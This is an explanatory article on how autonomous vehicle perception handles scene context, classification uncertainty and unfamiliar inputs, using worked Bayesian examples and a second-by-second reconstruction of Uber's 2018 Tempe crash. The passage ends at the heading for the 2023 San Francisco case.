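# Scene Context, Uncertainty and Unusual Inputs in Autonomous Vehicle Perception

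## What a driving system has to work out from its sensors

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a journey. The software uses a destination, a stream of sensor data and usually a map. Perception is the part of the software that works out from the sensor data where the road runs, what else is on it, how those things are moving and what the signals require. The car's next action depends on these conclusions, even though some of them are guesses.

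Some steps in a driving system use image-to-label classification, in which a neural network (a program that developers fit to examples by adjusting millions of numerical parameters) receives a picture and returns one word from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" or "truck". But a driver needs much more than an object's name. Most of the rest is scene context, meaning everything outside the object itself that bears on what it is, what it means and what it will do. This includes the place, other road users, signals, the time and past motion.

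How much harm a perception error does depends partly on whether a person is watching the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where software can drive wherever a person could. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must always watch the road. This counts as driver assistance even if the driver's hands are off the wheel. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no one to take over as long as it stays within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it has approval to drive. This domain can be narrow. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), the head of Tesla's AI team, described the least supervised form of the company's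 robotaxi service as operating in Austin at speeds below 40 miles per hour.

The same company often works at several levels of automation. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Tesla had unsupervised robotaxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas, and self-driving software in 1.3 million vehicles. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, has a licence from Transport for London for 15 cars in Uber's robotaxi service, initially with safety drivers aboard, according to OECD's *Uber and Wayve Launch Licensed Self-Driving Robotaxis in London* (2026). Private buyers will get Wayve's software from 2027, starting with hands-off Level 2 driving, according to a funding announcement from Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

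Waymo, the robotaxi company, maintains that improving a driver-assistance system does not lead to driverless operation. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that a supervising human resolves problems without noticing. Waymo has an interest in this argument because the standards it proposes reward its own head start, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out. Still, the narrower point about supervision seems right. A watching driver supplies context that the software lacks, and a driverless car has to get it some other way.

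### One person crossing the road

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour) at night, and 60 metres ahead a person is pushing a bicycle across the road from the left. This resembles the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

*Pensieve Perception* (Hess, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, explains what each sensor measures. A camera records light. It is cheap, has a long range in good light, and picks up colour and lettering. At night it needs a longer exposure, which blurs anything that moves, and a single image leaves an object's distance and true size ambiguous. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 400 nanoseconds has travelled 120 metres, so the surface is 60 metres away. Lidar works in darkness, but typical automotive units reach only about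 250 metres, and they record a person and bicycle as a cluster of points in space.

Radar does the timing with radio waves and copes well with rain and fog. It also measures radial velocity, the speed at which something approaches or recedes. That is very useful for a car ahead and much less so here: someone walking straight across the beam has almost no speed along it, so the reading looks much like that of a parked object. (Tesla drives on cameras alone, while Waymo insists on all three sensors.)

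Detection turns these measurements into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a size. Even the number of objects is uncertain, because the detector might report the person and bicycle as two objects or as one "cyclist".

Tracking joins detections over time into a track, a record of one object's position and speed. With ten detections a second, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between detections. The system can tell from a second's worth of frames, but not from a single frame, whether the person is walking or standing still. A track also keeps the person on record while a passing van hides them, as Hess notes.

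Prediction extends the track into the future. The car will reach the crossing point in four seconds, and the person will walk 5.6 metres in that time. If they are now five metres to the left of the car's path, they will be in it when the car arrives, but they may also stop or turn back. Prediction models therefore output several possible paths with a likelihood for each. Developers have trouble checking these likelihoods because a recording of real traffic shows only one outcome.

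The planner chooses the car's path and speed. It has to make progress, obey traffic rules, avoid harm, keep the ride comfortable and stay within the tyres' limits, and its choice may change what the person does. Under firm braking of 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 28 metres to stop, which leaves about two seconds before it is too late to stop at that rate. A system that spends those two seconds determining whether the object is a pedestrian or a cyclist has used all its available time on a distinction that barely affects what the car should do. A controller then converts the plan into braking and steering commands many times a second.

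### How a classifier arrives at one name

For each entry on its list, a classifier computes a raw score, which may be any number. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. With scores z₁ to zₖ for k classes, the share for class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

A classifier with three classes might give scores of 2.0 for "pedestrian", 1.6 for "cyclist" and 0.1 for "vehicle". Softmax converts these scores to shares of 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08. The label is the class with the highest share, so the output is "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.55. A slight shift in the evidence can change the label. If the cyclist score rises to 2.1 in the next frame, the shares become 0.44, 0.49 and 0.07, and the label changes to "cyclist".

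Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, because it depends only on the differences between them. Subtracting 10 from every score leaves the outputs unchanged. So the classifier can still return "pedestrian" at 0.55 when every score is low because nothing on the list fits. Some detectors add a "background" class or score each class separately. This helps, but those scores are also learned from whatever examples the developers had.

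The resulting label leaves out time, setting, objects not on the list, and how serious a mistake would be. "Pedestrian" applies to both someone waiting and someone stepping out. *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the University of Michigan and General Motors, gives the example of a pedestrian near a curb at noon and again at night in heavy rain, where the same signal calls for different actions. The survey proposes that a car keep a continuously updated record of its context, C(t), covering the map, nearby road users, weather and light, traffic rules, the state of the car and its occupants, and messages from road infrastructure.

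Most classifiers have no class for a mattress lying in the lane, so they have to mislabel it or treat it as background. Occupancy prediction avoids this problem by estimating which parts of the space around the car are filled, whatever fills them. Choosing the most probable class also treats all errors as equally serious. Given 0.55 for "plastic bag" and 0.45 for "person", this rule returns "plastic bag", although no sensible driver would act on that label when the object might well be a person.

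Deployed driving systems do more than classify images. They also track objects, measure distance and forecast motion. Since nobody proposes driving from labels alone, the useful question is where in the larger system a label alone still determines what happens next. It might select the motion model used to predict a tracked object's path, or it might lead the planner to ignore an object because the label suggests it is harmless.

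### What the system cannot know, and what it has not learned

A confidence of 0.55 can have different causes. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or missing information in the input and would not be removed by more training data. Hess gives the example of a child who may or may not be hidden behind a parked car. More recordings of other streets would not show whether a child is there, but a better view might. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive Alex Kendall describes a car that edged forward at a turn with a blocked view until the way was visible.

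Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more or better data could reduce it. When electric scooters first appeared, a detector trained on few examples of them could give uncertain estimates of their speed, even in perfect light. The person with the bicycle may raise both kinds of uncertainty if the night hides their outline and the training set contained few people pushing bicycles. Softmax gives a single number that does not distinguish the two kinds, although they need different remedies.

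An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the model's training data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead, which is so rare that a training set may contain nothing like it. The lanes beside the vehicle may be physically clear, so a system that looks only for free space would drive past. Whether an input is out-of-distribution is independent of whether the system is within its operational design domain, though the two are easily confused. A system that never leaves its domain will still meet things it has not learned, such as a car burning on an approved street in approved weather.

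### Modular and end-to-end designs in 2026

How much of this uncertainty reaches the planner depends on how a company connects the system's parts. In a modular design, separate subsystems handle detection, tracking, prediction and planning, and each passes on its results in a format that engineers have specified. Engineers can inspect each output to find the source of an error, but a subsystem can't pass on information that the format has no field for. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how programmers of early systems might record a vehicle's type, speed and turn signal, and discard everything else the sensors had detected.

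Hess defines an end-to-end design as one that developers can train as a whole, from raw sensor data to a motion plan or control commands. Training uses errors in the final plan to correct every part, including perception. The design may still have separate parts, but they no longer have to communicate only in categories chosen by hand.

Tesla has gone furthest in this direction, at least in its own account. One network takes in camera video, map and navigation data, audio and the car's own motion, and puts out the next steering and acceleration. The car no longer performs explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries as a step on the way, Elluswamy said in 2025, and part of his reason was that the interface between perception and planning loses information and makes it hard to carry uncertainty through. In June 2026 Elluswamy allowed that engineers can pass probability distributions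 across that interface, but said that in practice it does not work very well. (Tesla's undated web page *AI & Robotics* still describes 48 networks, which does not fit the talks and is probably older text.)

Elluswamy's examples are mostly about context. One car, with a long clear view ahead, moves into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Another waits for the last chicken to finish crossing. The company selected these clips, so they show that the behaviour can occur but not how often it fails. Elluswamy also acknowledges that the task is difficult. In his rough illustration, thirty seconds of input amounts to two billion tokens, or small units of data, which the network must reduce to two. The network could easily learn to rely on a coincidence, such as branches moving in the wind whenever drivers braked.

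Wayve also uses one network, and trains it on data from cars with only cameras and from cars that also have radar and lidar. Waymo's model has three main parts. An encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces objects, their attributes and embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learned in training. A vision-language model, trained on images and text together, provides hints about unusual scenes, but Waymo calls it too slow for real-time control. A decoder combines the outputs of both, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. A separate onboard layer then checks that path against physical limits and traffic law.

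Waymo's vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Kendall said in the Sequoia Capital interview that hybrids of rules and learning often combine the worst of both. Neither offered a measured comparison. They may also disagree less than they seem to, because Waymo trains the three parts of its system jointly, and its researcher Dragomir Anguelov, whom Understanding AI quotes, considers "end-to-end" a training method that does not dictate the system's layout.

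The layout does, however, affect how a class label is used and checked. Waymo keeps explicit objects and attributes partly so that software can check them while the car drives. A wrong class could therefore do harm at a definite place in the system, and an engineer could look for it there. Tesla's network can also report vehicles and traffic lights, but as side outputs for debugging. Hess points out that even when engineers can decode what a network represents about its surroundings, they can hardly tell how it used that information to choose a path. For example, a Tesla engineer could find "pedestrian" correctly reported in the log of a car that failed to brake and still have little idea why it failed.

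## What probability theory says is lost when a belief becomes a label

Probability theory treats the full set of softmax shares behind a label as a belief, and gives rules for acting on that belief and revising it when new evidence arrives. We can use these rules to work out what a car loses when one part of its system passes on only the label. The rules assume that the shares are correct probabilities. This is a large assumption, but we can grant it for now because the losses appear even when it holds.

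### Acting on the less likely possibility

Suppose something pale lies in the lane ahead, and the system's belief is 0.7 for a plastic bag, 0.2 for solid debris and 0.1 for a person. Let driving on cost 0 if the object is a bag, 20 if it is debris and 1,000 if it is a person, while braking costs 1 in every case. (The costs are only illustrative, and the unit doesn't matter.) The expected cost of an action is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability. For driving on, this comes to

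0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 104

so braking is better by a wide margin. A planner that receives only "plastic bag" puts the cost of driving on at 0 and keeps going.

Choosing the most probable class minimizes expected loss when every wrong answer is equally bad, as in a quiz. But here the best action depends mainly on the smallest probability in the belief. Even if the system could rule out debris, the probability of a person would have to fall below 1 in 1,000 before driving on had the lower expected loss. A belief that gives "plastic bag" a probability of 0.7 and one that gives it 0.9999 therefore produce the same label, but they can call for opposite actions.

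Sending the confidence along with the label recovers some of the lost information, but the planner also needs the probabilities of the alternatives. If an object has a 0.97 probability of being a bag and a 0.03 probability of being debris, driving on has an expected loss of 0.6 and is the right choice. If the 0.03 is instead the probability of a person, the expected loss is 30.

The losses also depend on the setting. With a lorry close behind, hard braking might have a loss of 150, which is worse than the expected loss of 104 from driving on (though gentle braking would probably be better than either). The car may also be able to look again before it acts. If a second look identified the object and added no loss of its own, the car would brake only for debris or a person, and its expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.3. A second look is therefore worth at most 0.7 in this example, and less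 if it uses up stopping distance.

*Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (Velez, Hemann and colleagues, 2014) builds this trade-off into a robot that looks for doors and signs inside buildings. The robot's planner adds a penalty for travel to the expected penalty for wrongly accepting or rejecting a detection, so the robot takes a detour for a better view only when it expects the detour to lower the total. The planner detected objects better than the alternatives tested, both in simulation and on a real robot. A car faces much the same trade-off when it edges forward at a turn where its view is blocked.

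### Context as a starting point

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 4 to 1 for a pedestrian mean a probability of 4/5, or 0.8. The rule is

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the object is a pedestrian before the image comes in, based for example on how common pedestrians are at this kind of place and time of day. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the image is if the object is a pedestrian than if it is something else. Much of scene context's contribution to recognition comes through the prior odds.

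If an image has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of a pedestrian, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.8 where pedestrians and other objects are equally common. In the middle of a block, where the prior odds might be 1 to 50, the same image gives odds of 4 to 50, or a probability of about 0.07. Both answers are correct given their priors. If the mid-block prior is right, only about seven in a hundred mid-block objects that look like this are pedestrians, and a system that ignored location would greatly overestimate that share.

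Further sightings can overcome the prior. Three independent images, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 64, which raises the odds of a pedestrian from 1 to 50 to 64 to 50, a probability of about 0.56. But a system that discards its history restarts from the prior odds at every frame and gets a probability of 0.07 each time. Voting on the labels doesn't help, because the system labels all three frames "not a pedestrian" even though the combined evidence favours a pedestrian.

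Independence is a strong condition because it requires that, once the true class is fixed, an error in one image makes an error in the next no more likely. Successive camera frames rarely meet it, since a shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably cause the same error a tenth of a second later. Velez and colleagues point out that when a robot stands still before an unchanging scene, images after the first handful should add nothing new. Their update therefore uses the probability of the new observation given both the object and all the earlier observations. If a second frame repeats the first, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

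The table starts from prior odds of 1 to 50 and a first ratio of 4. In the correlated case, each new frame carries half as much evidence as the one before, so the ratios run 4, 2, 1.41 and so on.

| Frames seen | Independent | Correlated | History discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

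With correlated frames, the probability of a pedestrian never gets much past 0.24, however many frames the car records. A system that wrongly treated the frames as independent would be almost certain of a pedestrian after ten frames, or one second, perhaps because it had recorded the same shadow ten times. A different view helps more than a repeat of the same one. A moving car gets some variety as its position changes, and a second type of sensor adds more because it tends to have different faults.

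A prior that is right on average can still be dangerous. Odds of 1 to 50 that a pedestrian is present may be accurate for a stretch of road overall, but they delay recognition of someone who is crossing it. The stronger the prior against a pedestrian, the longer the delay. Starting from odds of 1 to 10,000, the system needs seven independent sightings to get past even odds. If the prior is exactly zero, no number of sightings is enough, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. A rule that pedestrians appear only at marked crossings sets the prior to zero everywhere else.

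The car should still brake at the first sighting, because at a probability of 0.07 driving on has an expected loss of about 74 under the earlier figures, against 1 for braking. A strong prior is most dangerous when the system then assigns a label, which turns 0.07 into "not a pedestrian" and removes the reason to brake.

It is also easy to count a prior twice, because a classifier's output already reflects the mix of classes in its training data. If that data had one pedestrian for every four other objects, an output of 0.8 implies a likelihood ratio of 16, because 1/4 × 16 gives odds of 4 to 1. A network trained on whole street scenes may also have learned that pedestrians are rare mid-block, so multiplying by prior odds of 1 to 50 would count that rarity again.

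*On Perceptual Uncertainty in Autonomous Driving under Consideration of Contextual Awareness* (Saad, Bangalore and colleagues, 2022) measures the benefit of context in simulated traffic. It uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a relative of probability theory in which a system can leave part of its belief uncommitted. Taking context into account cut uncertainty by at least a factor of ten. Lower uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because the mid-block prior makes a system more confident that nobody is there even when somebody is.

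### Class and motion together

Past detections matter even more for estimating speed than for estimating class. Suppose each detection places a person with a typical error of 20 centimetres. Two detections a tenth of a second apart then give the person's speed with an error of about 2.8 metres per second, twice walking pace. Two detections a full second apart reduce the error to about 0.28 metres per second. Uber's software lost this benefit in the Tempe crash because it discarded its tracking history each time it changed the pedestrian's label.

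A Bayesian tracker keeps one joint belief about an object's class, c, and its state, s, meaning its position and velocity. At each new measurement, z, the tracker moves every possible state forward in the way that class tends to move, and then multiplies each possibility by the probability of the measurement:

p(sₜ, c | z₁…zₜ) ∝ p(zₜ | sₜ, c) × ∫ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, c) p(sₜ₋₁, c | z₁…zₜ₋₁) dsₜ₋₁

The sign ∝ means the tracker rescales the results so they add up to 1. When the leading class changes, the tracker keeps the earlier evidence, because the last term still contains it. Motion also becomes evidence about class. If the belief is 0.6 for a vehicle and 0.4 for a pedestrian, and the object then moves sideways in a way that is ten times as probable for a pedestrian, the pedestrian's share rises to 0.87, even if the picture of the object is no clearer.

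The forecast follows the same logic. It is a sum over the classes, each weighted by its probability:

p(future path | past) = Σ p(c | past) × p(future path | c, past positions)

Suppose a perception system assigns a roadside object a probability of 0.6 of being a parked vehicle and 0.4 of being a cyclist, and that the chance of entering the lane in the next three seconds is 0.01 for a parked vehicle and 0.30 for a cyclist. The probability that the object enters the lane is then 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.30, or about 0.13. A system that keeps only the label "parked vehicle" would estimate it as 0.01.

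Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) report in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* that forecasting methods typically kept only the class label. In recordings that Lyft made in Palo Alto, the most probable class changed at some point for 2.1% of the tracked objects. Most of these changes were to or from "unknown", but in one case a pedestrian waiting to cross next to the recording car became a "car". Majority voting over half a second corrected only 1–3% of the switches because the wrong labels lasted too long, as one would expect if frames share their errors.

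Ivanovic and colleagues then built HAICU, a forecasting network that receives all the class probabilities along with each object's past states. They tested it on recordings from Tokyo in which the class probabilities were less extreme than Lyft's. Its most likely forecast for three seconds ahead was 1.35 metres from the true position on average, compared with 1.41 metres when the same network received only the top class. That difference is hardly bigger than the statistical error. The gain was clearer in how much probability the forecasts gave to the path the object actually took.

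A version that followed the sum literally, with a separate output for each class, did worse than both, at 1.64 metres. Ivanovic and colleagues think this is because the outputs trained together and competed to explain the same path. So the formula defines the right forecast but not how to train a network to produce it. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, later connected HAICU to a planner, but their driving benchmark supplied no class probabilities, so the better driving scores with HAICU can't be attributed directly to those probabilities.

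### Evidence that something is there

Sometimes the car can do without a class altogether. An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and keeps, for each cell, the probability that something fills it. Write m for "filled" and f for "free". After measurement number t, Bayes' rule gives

p(m | z₁…zₜ) = p(zₜ | m) × p(m | z₁…zₜ₋₁) / p(zₜ | z₁…zₜ₋₁)

This assumes that, given the true state of the cell, the earlier measurements do not help to predict the new one. The equation for f has the same denominator, so dividing the first equation by the second removes it and leaves the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

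Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + log [p(zₜ | m) / p(zₜ | f)]

Here L is the logarithm of the odds that the cell is filled. Each measurement therefore costs one addition per cell.

Suppose a cell starts at a probability of 0.1, and lidar gets an echo from a filled cell 70% of the time and from a free one 10% of the time. The ratio for an echo is 7, so each echo adds 1.95 to L. The first echo raises the probability to 0.44 and the second raises it to 0.84. If the next pulse passes through, the ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third, which subtracts 1.10 from L and lowers the probability to 0.64. Velez and colleagues use a recursion of the same form for whether an object exists at a given place, but theirs corrects for correlated observations. The plain grid lacks this correction, so it can become overconfident in the way the table shows.

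The plain grid also assumes that nothing moves. If a van produces ten echoes in a cell and then drives away, sixteen pulses must pass through it before the odds drop below even, which takes 1.6 seconds at ten scans a second. Designers can limit L or let old evidence fade.

A grid like this registers a mattress even if "mattress" isn't a listed class, and learned occupancy networks aim to estimate occupancy directly from sensor data. But a plastic bag can also fill a cell, and the probability of 0.84 doesn't distinguish it from a person or predict where either will be in two seconds. A planner that has to treat a bag and a person differently still needs some belief about what the object is.

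### No share for "none of these"

Each softmax output is a probability given that the object belongs to one of the known classes. To get the actual probability of a pedestrian, the system would have to multiply the pedestrian output by the probability that the object belongs to a known class. If that probability were 0.6, a softmax output of 0.95 would become 0.57. Bayes' rule could supply the missing factor, but only with an estimate of how often unknown objects produce images like this one, and developers have no examples of the objects they failed to think of.

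The highest softmax probability is a partial substitute. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks, 2016) reported that this probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar images than for correctly classified ones, although softmax seldom spreads probability evenly across the classes. This tendency holds across many images but can fail badly for particular objects.

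Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the failures are inherent in the methods. Being unsure which label applies is different from being unsure whether any of them does. A network may split its probability between two known classes when it sees a blurred but ordinary cyclist. A network trained only on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog a truck, because its training never required it to learn what distinguishes a dog from either.

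Other methods measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used such a method to pick out dogs. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network's features for dogs largely overlapped with its features for cats.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines mathematically whether a better algorithm, with enough data, could overcome this problem. The algorithm trains only on known classes, then must classify known inputs and flag unknown ones, which make up a proportion α of the inputs it receives after training. Detection is "learnable" if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its family of classifiers allows as training examples accumulate, and if a single rate of improvement holds for every combination of known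 and unknown inputs under consideration.

Detection is provably not learnable for any nontrivial family of classifiers when all combinations are possible, because known and unknown objects can overlap. In the simplest case, every object produces the same blurred image. If a fraction α of the objects are unknown, answering "known" gives an error rate of α, and answering "unknown" gives 1 − α. "Known" is therefore the better answer when α is 0.1, and "unknown" is better when α is 0.9. Since the training data are identical in both cases, no algorithm can choose the better answer in both.

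Removing the overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues showed that detection remains unlearnable if three further conditions hold:

- For every input, the family has at least one classifier that flags it as unknown.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, which limits how many inputs its classifiers can split into "known" and "unknown" in every possible way.
- There is no upper limit on how many inputs a classifier in the family may accept as known.

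Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size generally meet all three when their inputs can vary continuously. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because there are finitely many of them. With a single known class, however, the family must then contain almost every possible way of dividing those images, so meeting the condition doesn't help in practice.

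Detection can still succeed when a clear gap separates known inputs from unknown ones and the family of classifiers is suitable. It may be impossible when the two are similar, a case Fang and colleagues leave largely open. They conclude that in practice nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper, has similar impossibility results for algorithms that only need to rank known inputs above unknown ones, so the difficulty does not come from a badly chosen threshold.

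Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of training examples needed differ from case to case, with no common limit. They also allowed any classifier. Absence of overlap between known and unknown inputs was still not enough, which disproved a conjecture from the 2022 work. If the gap between them is wider than some known distance τ, however, a detector can use a simple rule that accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts an unknown input, and its false alarms decline as examples fill in the known region. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that existing detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have such helpful properties.

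These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't rule out a useful detector. How much they matter on the road depends on how far an unusual input is from the training data. A mattress on an empty motorway may be far from anything in the training set. A new kind of scooter among bicycles probably isn't, and at long range, where each covers a few pixels, the scooter may look no different from the bicycles.

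### What a label still does well

Labels are often right, and they carry a lot of information. The classifier behind the Tokyo recordings ranked the correct class first 96.8% of the time. When Ivanovic and colleagues labeled every road user in one scene a pedestrian with complete certainty, HAICU forecast walking speeds for all of them, including the cars. The network had evidently learned to associate that label with a good deal of information about movement.

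Labels are also easier to test than probabilities. An engineer can compare the label "pedestrian" with a human's annotation of the same frame, but can't check a probability of 0.1 against a single frame. The engineer can also write a traffic rule that refers to the label.

Compactness is a stronger argument for labels across a whole scene than for one object, where sending eleven numbers instead of one adds very little data. The busiest Tokyo scene had 75 road users, and with eleven possible classes for each, there are about 10⁷⁸ combinations. Every real system has to simplify these somehow, and the car must eventually choose one action. The calculations above favour simplifying late, after the system has taken account of history and how harmful each error would be.

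But they all start from numbers that a real car would have to obtain. Bayes' rule combines wrong probabilities in the same way as right ones, and probability theory cannot show whether a given network can produce good ones. Lyft's system gave its most likely class an average probability of more than 90%, even though its labels sometimes switched, and on that data HAICU gained almost nothing from the full set of probabilities.

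The requirement is even harder to meet when hitting a person is so much worse than braking for a bag. In the plastic bag example, the car has to distinguish a 1 in 500 chance of a person from a 1 in 2,000 chance, because only the first calls for braking. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the objects a system calls bags are people, a developer would need to check about 3,000 independent cases and find no people among them. The developer would have to compare the stated probabilities with outcomes again for rain and dusk, because good results on clear afternoons don't guarantee good results in those conditions.

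## Two crashes reconstructed second by second

The logs from two crashes are detailed enough to trace how the software interpreted a person from first detection to impact. The first is Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in March 2018. The second happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, ran over and dragged a woman just after another driver had hit her.

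### Tempe, March 2018

Uber's car was a Volvo with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and a set of cameras. It was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour (mph) on a route that Uber had mapped in advance, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. At 9:58 p.m. a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a point with no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the logs from Uber. This timeline condenses the one in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

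| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
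| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but Uber's software wrongly predicted where she was going. It normally predicted an object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal that depended on its class. For instance, it assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

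When an object's class changed, however, the software stopped using its tracking history. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software treated her as a new object each time it relabelled her. At 3.9 seconds it had about three-tenths of a second of history under the label "vehicle". With the 20-centimetre position error assumed in the earlier tracking example, that is enough to measure speed only to within about 0.9 metres per second, most of a walking pace. With so little history, the prediction depended heavily on the goal attached to the label, so the software predicted a vehicle driving along its lane.

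The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds, it therefore planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as one. The NTSB attributes that to the absence of a crosswalk, because Uber's design did not account for jaywalking. The agency does not explain how location affected the classifier, but the result looks much like the effect of a prior probability of zero for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

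#### The suppressed second

Uber's software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, a feature Uber called action suppression withheld braking for one second while the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The worry had some basis, since other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the eighteen months before the crash, though the NTSB doesn't specify how many of these collisions followed needless braking.

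The operator was supposed to intervene if needed during that second, but the software did not alert her when the second began, according to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without trying to reduce the force of the impact.

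Rough arithmetic with the logged speeds suggests that the one-second suppression of braking was not the main problem, because the car was already too close to stop when it began. The car was then about 22 metres from the woman. If it had started braking at that moment, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, because braking under those limits took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. To stop completely, it had to start braking about 42 metres away from her, which was roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. At that time the software was predicting that a bicycle would ride along the next lane.

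The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off when the car was driving itself because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and estimated that its system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact.

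#### Uber's fixes and the NTSB's verdict

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It also removed action suppression, let braking build up four times as fast, allowed the car to brake hard to reduce the impact of a collision it couldn't avoid, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. Uber reported that this version classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The NTSB passed this on as the company's claim about its own product. The new version included other changes too, so the result can't be attributed to any one fix. Because the new version classified the pedestrian correctly, the test also doesn't show whether keeping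 the tracking history would have been enough if the labels had kept switching.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. A camera in the car showed that she looked down 6 seconds before the car hit the woman and did not look up until about a second before impact. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

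The NTSB also cited Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut back to a single safety driver per car less than five months before the crash. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

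This verdict does not clear the software. Uber knew that its system was unfinished and relied on a human operator to compensate for its failures, so the crash required both to fail. The NTSB found that Uber had inadequately managed the system's inability to classify a pedestrian crossing mid-block and predict her path.

### San Francisco, October 2023

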